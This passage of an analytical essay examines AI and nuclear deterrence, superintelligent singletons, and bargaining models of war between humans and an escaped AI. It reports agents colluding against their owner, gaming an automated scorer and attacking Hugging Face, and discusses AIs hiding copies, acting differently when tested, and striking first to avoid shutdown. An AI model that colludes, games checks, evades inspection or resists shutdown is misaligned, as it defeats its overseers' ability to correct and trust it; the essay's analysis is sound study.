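The association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. Israel doesn't officially admit that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that calls for an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law does not make clear whether officers or machines would launch the missiles.

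None of these statements is a treaty, and governments have not agreed on what human control means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions or terms such as "human in the loop". In the Pentagon's usage, a human in the loop must approve a target before a weapon can attack it. A human *on* the loop can stop an attack, but the machine does not need permission to begin one.

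The wording also affects how much of the process a promise covers. A US law for the 2025 financial year required human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The 2022 joint statement by the US, Britain and France also covered actions critical to *informing* nuclear decisions. If a president ordered a launch because an AI system had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles, the launch would still comply with the US law as long as people carried out the order.

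A promise about information could protect the kind of human judgement that caught a false alarm in 1983. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had no proof, but he had a few minutes to think and he distrusted the new system. A government could keep someone in Petrov's place and still lose the benefit of that person's judgement if the computer seemed too reliable to question or left only seconds to decide.

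## A unified superintelligence: whether it could deter, and be deterred

Promises of human control over nuclear weapons depend on each AI system continuing to serve the government that owns it. The British novelist D. F. Jones imagined the opposite in *Colossus* (1966), in which the United States hands its nuclear weapons to a computer that soon discovers the Soviet Union has built one too. The two machines make contact and fire missiles when their governments cut the connection. They then join and impose peace on the world by threatening to kill people who resist.

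A single intelligence might also come to rule in two other ways. One state's superintelligence could give that state power over all the others, or one AI could escape human control. Any of these outcomes might end war between states, but they differ in who would give the orders and in what governments might do beforehand to prevent them.

### When one state wins

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-maker at the top. The decision-maker must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control important matters such as taxes and the division of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A machine might rule almost unnoticed, doing little more than stopping people from attacking one another.

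The argument that a singleton would end war extends an old argument for government to the whole world. Texas does not build missiles to defend itself against Oklahoma, because a federal government stands above both. A singleton could also solve the commitment problem, since a declining state would not need to attack a rising neighbour if the singleton could hold that neighbour to its promises. Bostrom also expects a singleton to end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war.

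Part of this is true by definition, because a ruler that could not stop a war would not be a singleton. Ordinary governments also claim a monopoly of force, yet most wars today are civil wars, and these cause most war deaths, as the philosopher Simon Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* A state that used superintelligence to conquer the world might face rebellion in every country, unless its surveillance and weapons were good enough to prevent it.

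A singleton able to abolish war could still govern terribly. When a single state is badly governed, its people can emigrate, its competitors may overtake it, and other countries may intervene or set a better example. Bostrom points out that none of these remedies would help under a bad singleton, which might last forever. Humanity would then have lost control of its future even if nobody had died, so people could have an existential fear of a singleton even if it would end war.

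Katzke and Futerman warned that superintelligence could make a coup at home easier. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a forum essay, argues that superintelligence would probably lead to a global dictatorship whichever country built it. The argument assumes that the system would obey one person. Its designers could require several officials to agree before it acted, but they would have to build in this requirement before anyone had enough power to refuse it.

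Rendall and colleagues warn that a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", citing the political scientist Maurizio Tinnirello. They also list him, with Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, among those who think that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world. Tinnirello starts from offensive realism, the theory that great powers seek as much power as they can because nobody will protect them. On that theory, a state has every reason to seek a monopoly of force, and its rivals have every reason to stop it. A singleton would remove the danger of rival powers that nobody restrains, but it would create the danger of a single power that nobody can resist. Deudney's earlier book *Bounding Power* (2007) argued that people need protection from both.

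The attempt to create a singleton could also start the war it was meant to prevent, since rivals might attack before it was complete. Bostrom acknowledges this risk where opponents still have significant power, but adds that trying to prevent a singleton can also be dangerous. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attempt causes a nuclear war, and a 20 per cent chance that the singleton, once established, is a permanent tyranny. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. If the present system carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war each year, the chance of avoiding one falls to 72 per cent after about 33 years. Over a century the singleton looks safer, but only to someone who thinks a permanent tyranny is no worse than a nuclear war. Leaders would also have to accept the 10 per cent risk immediately, for a benefit that mostly goes to later generations.

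Until the leading state can disarm its rivals, it is still vulnerable to nuclear retaliation and does not have a singleton. Some analysts also expect spies to steal any breakthrough before the leader can exploit it. Rendall and colleagues reply that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but a government cannot use it to tell whether its submarines are safe.

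### Promises that machines could enforce

States might get some of the benefits of a singleton without submitting to one. Bostrom suggests that a single moral code could spread to everyone if its followers treated one another better than they treated outsiders. Suppose following the code lowers a state's payoff by 20, and good treatment from all the other states would raise it by 100. If a share *f* of states already follow the code, joining changes a state's payoff by 100*f* − 20. The first few states to join would therefore lose by it, but once more than a fifth have joined, others gain by joining too, provided that members can tell who is cheating.

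AI might help prevent both cheating and broken promises. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could monitor arms control agreements and might let countries make binding commitments. A rising state could, for example, put its missiles under an AI system that refused to fire them in support of new territorial demands. A worried neighbour would inspect the system first, and nobody could change its instructions without the consent of both governments. In the earlier example of a preventive war, such a system would let the declining state trust an offer it otherwise could not, a permanent share of 45 instead of the 40 it expected from fighting.

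The neighbour would have to be sure that the system it had inspected controlled the missiles, and that no other missiles existed. It would also need to know how the system would behave in a real crisis. This may be the hardest part because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, today's leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. An inspector might approve a system that would ignore its instructions in a crisis.

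Binding commitments can also make threats more dangerous. In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 100, one state expects 40 from a war and the other 20. If the first orders a machine to attack unless it gets 79, and nobody can cancel the order, the second does better to accept 21 than to fight. But the second may have given its own machine the same kind of order, with a demand for 59. The two demands add up to 138, so the machines would start a war that both governments wanted to avoid. Each state has a reason to hurry, because the one that commits first gets the better bargain.

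Monitoring looks more promising. Governments resist inspections partly because inspectors learn their secrets. An AI inspector could examine everything in a data centre, report only whether the owner had broken an agreed limit, and keep no record of the rest. In the earlier example of an intelligence service watching for a rival's superintelligence, about 70 per cent of the alarms were false. If AI inspections raised the detection rate to 95 per cent and cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, about 17 per cent of the alarms would be false.

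Both governments would need to trust the inspector, however. Each might suspect the other of tampering with it. It might also cooperate with the AI systems it was supposed to inspect.

### Evidence that AI agents can act together

AI agents have already cooperated against their owner's wishes, although they all belonged to one company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises and meant to keep them apart, but agents collaborated anyway, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which was carried out for METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems.

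About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Some had exercises that were accidentally impossible and looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. One agent organised much of the effort. While it was active, it issued roughly a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 agents chosen at random had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed rules for claiming, pausing and vetoing work.

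Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own exercise but would give the group information. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), one agent wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective". It tried to delay, then apparently agreed to an experiment that would end in its own failure.

This is striking, but an agent that expected to fail anyway would lose little by giving up its own exercise. Wijk and colleagues explain that many agents had seen an answer obtained by cheating and wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. Agents in this position sometimes took the risks. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the group, perhaps because they never found it. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and warn that these readers were often unreliable.

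Training also helps explain the habit of cooperation. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve goals together. In September the company announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. The agents in the July incident therefore had similar training, a common problem and nothing to gain from one another's failure.

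American and Chinese military systems would be built by different makers and ordered to defeat each other. If one proposed an alliance, the other might report it or use the offer to set a trap. The incident shows that keeping agents apart and giving each its own task may not prevent cooperation, but not that rival systems would trust each other enough to unite. They might still share an interest that their owners did not, such as avoiding being switched off. Understanding AI raises the possibility that agents trained to collaborate could persuade strangers to pursue goals that no user wanted, or be persuaded themselves, but what they would do is still unknown.

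*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, includes a story with the opposite ending to *Colossus*. In it, an American AGI takes over the country's defences on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours a Chinese AGI judges it an almost certain threat and attacks, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. Both plots are possible, and we can't tell from the METR investigation which is more likely.

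If rival systems did unite, their threats would be easier to believe than a president's. A president who orders a nuclear strike has to expect retaliation against his own country. The fictional computer Colossus controls the weapons that would retaliate and has no population of its own to protect, so it could threaten a single city without risking a wider war, and it would not need to fire often. States would stop fighting one another because none of them could use its weapons without Colossus's permission. People would still live under a nuclear threat, but they could no longer vote out whoever was making it.

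### Why humans and an AI might fail to make peace

An AI that had escaped its owner might prefer a settlement to a war. Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war to ask whether humans could reach one with it. He considers AI systems that have roughly human abilities and aims that conflict with ours, and that can plan around what we do. They would not need a government at first. They might begin with strikes against the companies that employed them, then pool money and organise their own protection, or fight a civil war within a weak state.

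Suppose a war would destroy a share *d* of everything in dispute. Humans think they would win with probability *h*, and the AI thinks it would win with probability *a*. Each side will fight unless a deal gives it at least what it expects from war, so no deal can satisfy both when

(*h* + *a*)(1 − *d*) > 1.

If war would destroy a fifth of the total, no deal is possible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 per cent. For example, war would follow if humans put their chances at 90 per cent and the AI put its own at 50 per cent. If war would destroy half, a deal would exist however overconfident the two sides were, so fear of a destructive war can make up for poor information.

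But that works only if both sides mind the destruction. Suppose burnt cities and failed harvests would halve the value of the prize for humans, while the AI would lose nothing it cared about. If humans gave themselves a 90 per cent chance of winning and the AI gave itself 60 per cent, humans would expect war to yield 0.45 of the prize's original value and the AI would expect 0.6. These add up to 1.05, more than the whole prize, so no deal could satisfy both. If the AI also stood to lose half, its expectation would fall to 0.3 and the total to 0.75, leaving plenty of room for a deal.

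Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win. Test scores are a poor guide to an AI's chances in a war, and there is no past war of this kind to learn from. AI systems may behave unexpectedly in new conditions, make decisions far faster than people and weigh evidence differently. Humans might also refuse to see AIs as opponents. An official who thinks of AI as an obedient tool will put the human chance of victory at 100 per cent and see nothing to negotiate.

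Even with perfect information, neither side could easily trust the other to keep a bargain. AI systems tend to improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may learn to improve themselves, so an AI that accepted modest terms this year could demand better ones next year. Some of the most important things the two sides would negotiate over would also change the balance of power. Allowing the AI to improve itself a little would make it a little stronger, while accepting an off switch would make it much weaker. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground gains a military advantage.

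If war began, it might be hard to limit. Schelling argued that enemies keep wars limited by stopping at lines that both can recognise, such as a coast or the first use of nuclear weapons. These lines work best when each side has something similar to protect. An army may spare the enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own, but an AI might have no cities or civilians, and diseases would not harm it. Its data centres might be inside human cities, so attacking them would kill people. In Goldstein's example, a side that expects its opponent to show restraint gets a payoff of 0.4 from fighting a limited war and 0.3 from fighting an all-out one. If it expects an all-out attack, it gets 0 from restraint and 0.1 from fighting back without limits. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if the other side is more likely than not to show it too.

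He proposes several ways to make peace easier.

- Researchers could measure AI abilities better, run war games and study how AI systems reach their decisions, so that both sides had a similar idea of who would win.
- Governments could limit how fast AI improves and forbid systems to improve themselves.
- Humans could give AI systems something to protect, such as property, the right to make contracts or a territory in Antarctica.
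- AI systems could become citizens of existing democracies, or have a democratic state of their own.

Goldstein also wants to make it harder for AI systems to unite against people, by building them to different designs and encouraging each to identify with a particular country. This conflicts with the hope that AI will end war between states. An AI loyal to China and another loyal to the United States would be less likely to unite, but more useful to their governments in a war between the two countries. Limiting the speed of AI progress would require the kind of agreement that Washington and Beijing have not reached. Better measurement has fewer drawbacks, and would be useful even if no AI ever rebelled.

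### Whether control provokes the danger

Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that an AGI might come to see humans as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them for that reason. Totschnig thinks most research on escaped AI neglects this danger because it assumes that the AI would harm people while pursuing some other aim. If humans and the AGI could destroy each other, an all-out war might follow. Totschnig therefore argues that attempts to keep AI under control could bring about the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

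Suppose an AI values being left alone or winning a war at 100, and being shut down at 0. If it expects humans to shut it down with probability *s* and thinks it could win a war with probability *w*, attacking is the better choice when

*w* > 1 − *s*.

An AI that gave itself a 30 per cent chance of winning would attack only if it thought a shutdown was more than 70 per cent likely. If new controls convinced it that a shutdown was 80 per cent likely, they would provoke an attack, as Totschnig fears. But good controls would also make an attack less likely to succeed. If they cut the AI's chance of winning to 5 per cent, it would attack only if it thought a shutdown was more than 95 per cent likely.

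Control therefore makes war more likely if it alarms the AI more than it weakens the AI. The worst combination would be strict rules and a system capable of evading them. Totschnig's argument is strongest for an AI that is already powerful and has aims of its own that it could not achieve if shut down. It is a weak reason to relax control over today's systems, which people can still correct, retrain or switch off.

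### What a superintelligence would mind losing

To deter an AI, humans would need to threaten something it valued and be able to carry out the threat. They would also need to convince it that they would not carry out the threat if it behaved, because a system that expects people to shut it down whatever it does has no reason to obey.

| Human threat | Why an AI might mind | How it might escape the loss |
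|---|---|---|
| Deleting one copy | It would lose unfinished work | Other copies could pursue the same aim |
| Destroying data centres and chip factories | It needs them to act on a large scale | It could hide its equipment or learn to run on less |
| Refusing to work or trade | It may need people to run mines and power stations | It could build robots or find people willing to help |
| Taking away its property or territory | It would lose resources | It could defend them once it was strong enough |

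Copies make punishment much less effective. Suppose an AI has hidden 1,000 copies of itself, and investigators have an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding them all is about 0.004 per cent. An AI that cared more about its goal than about any particular copy's survival might not mind losing the other 999. The agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved a little like this when they risked their own exercises for the group, though some of them had little to lose.

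A backup on a hard disk can't do much by itself, however, so an AI that lost most of its data centres would lose time and influence even if its software survived. Humans could therefore more credibly threaten its ability to act than its existence. Carrying out the threat would also hurt humans, since hospitals, banks and food suppliers might depend on the same data centres. The threat would weaken as AI needed fewer chips, or as robots took over maintaining power stations. Humans might then be tempted to attack while they still could, which is the commitment problem again.

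Rivalry between states would give the AI another way to counter threats to destroy it. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that it might send copies of its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. It would approach governments with little to lose. If each of ten governments had a one-in-ten chance of accepting, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one did. Other states that threatened to destroy every copy would then be threatening to attack that country too.

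Goldstein does not claim his model applies to an AI far stronger than humans. People don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill, because the ants can do them almost no harm. Deterrence might work against an AI about as powerful as humans, but it would weaken as the AI grew stronger. Rendall and colleagues similarly think people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent.

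A superintelligence might leave people alive for its own reasons. *A critique of MIRI's The Problem* points out that humans build fences and develop vaccines instead of exterminating every species that could harm them, and suggests that a superintelligence could likewise contain a threat without eliminating it. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that extinction is certain, but people contained this way would still have lost control of their future.

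*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* gives a more selfish reason for restraint. If several superintelligences competed, people could flee from one that took too much. A single superintelligence might still hold back, like an autocrat who taxes his subjects without ruining them because he wants their taxes next year as well. Suppose an AI could take 40 a year from human output forever, or seize everything now for a gain of 500. If it discounts future income by 5 per cent a year, the annual payments are worth 800 and it lets people keep producing. At 10 per cent, they are worth only 400 and it seizes everything.

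This depends on people remaining productive by the AI's standards. If machines could use the same land and energy to earn it 60 a year, the AI would gain by replacing people, however patient it was. Competition between superintelligences would protect people better, but they might go to war with one another. Neither a single superintelligence nor competing ones would hold back out of fear of humans.

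### Whether the prospect restrains states now

A superintelligence could not itself deter anyone from building it, because it would not yet exist, whereas a submarine that deters an attack is at sea before the attack begins. Until it was built, a superintelligence could not make demands or promise to spare those who complied. Any restraint would therefore have to come from governments' own beliefs about what would happen if they or someone else built it.

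Governments that fear a rival will win have reasons to race or attack, and the hope of winning gives them another reason to race. A government that expected to run a benevolent singleton might accept a high risk of war because it would think it was ending war permanently. Few governments seem to be planning for the possibility that their own military systems will join a rival's. Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches would make a real Colossus less likely, but governments also have older reasons to do that, such as fear of accidents and disobedient officers.

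The prospect of an escaped AI gives a state the clearest reason to hold back, because the danger would not depend on a rival's intentions. So far, it has led to little beyond channels for discussing incidents. Actual misbehaviour by a weaker system seems to have had more effect. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI slowed some of its research and strengthened its security after the Hugging Face attack. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

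Bostrom thinks a catastrophe could build support for a world order strong enough to prevent the next one. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Neither became a singleton, but governments accepted limits on their freedom that they would probably have rejected a few years earlier. A superintelligence that took control on its first attempt would leave governments no chance to respond in this way. Fear will therefore probably restrain them in time only if they are first convinced of the danger by failures that humanity survives.
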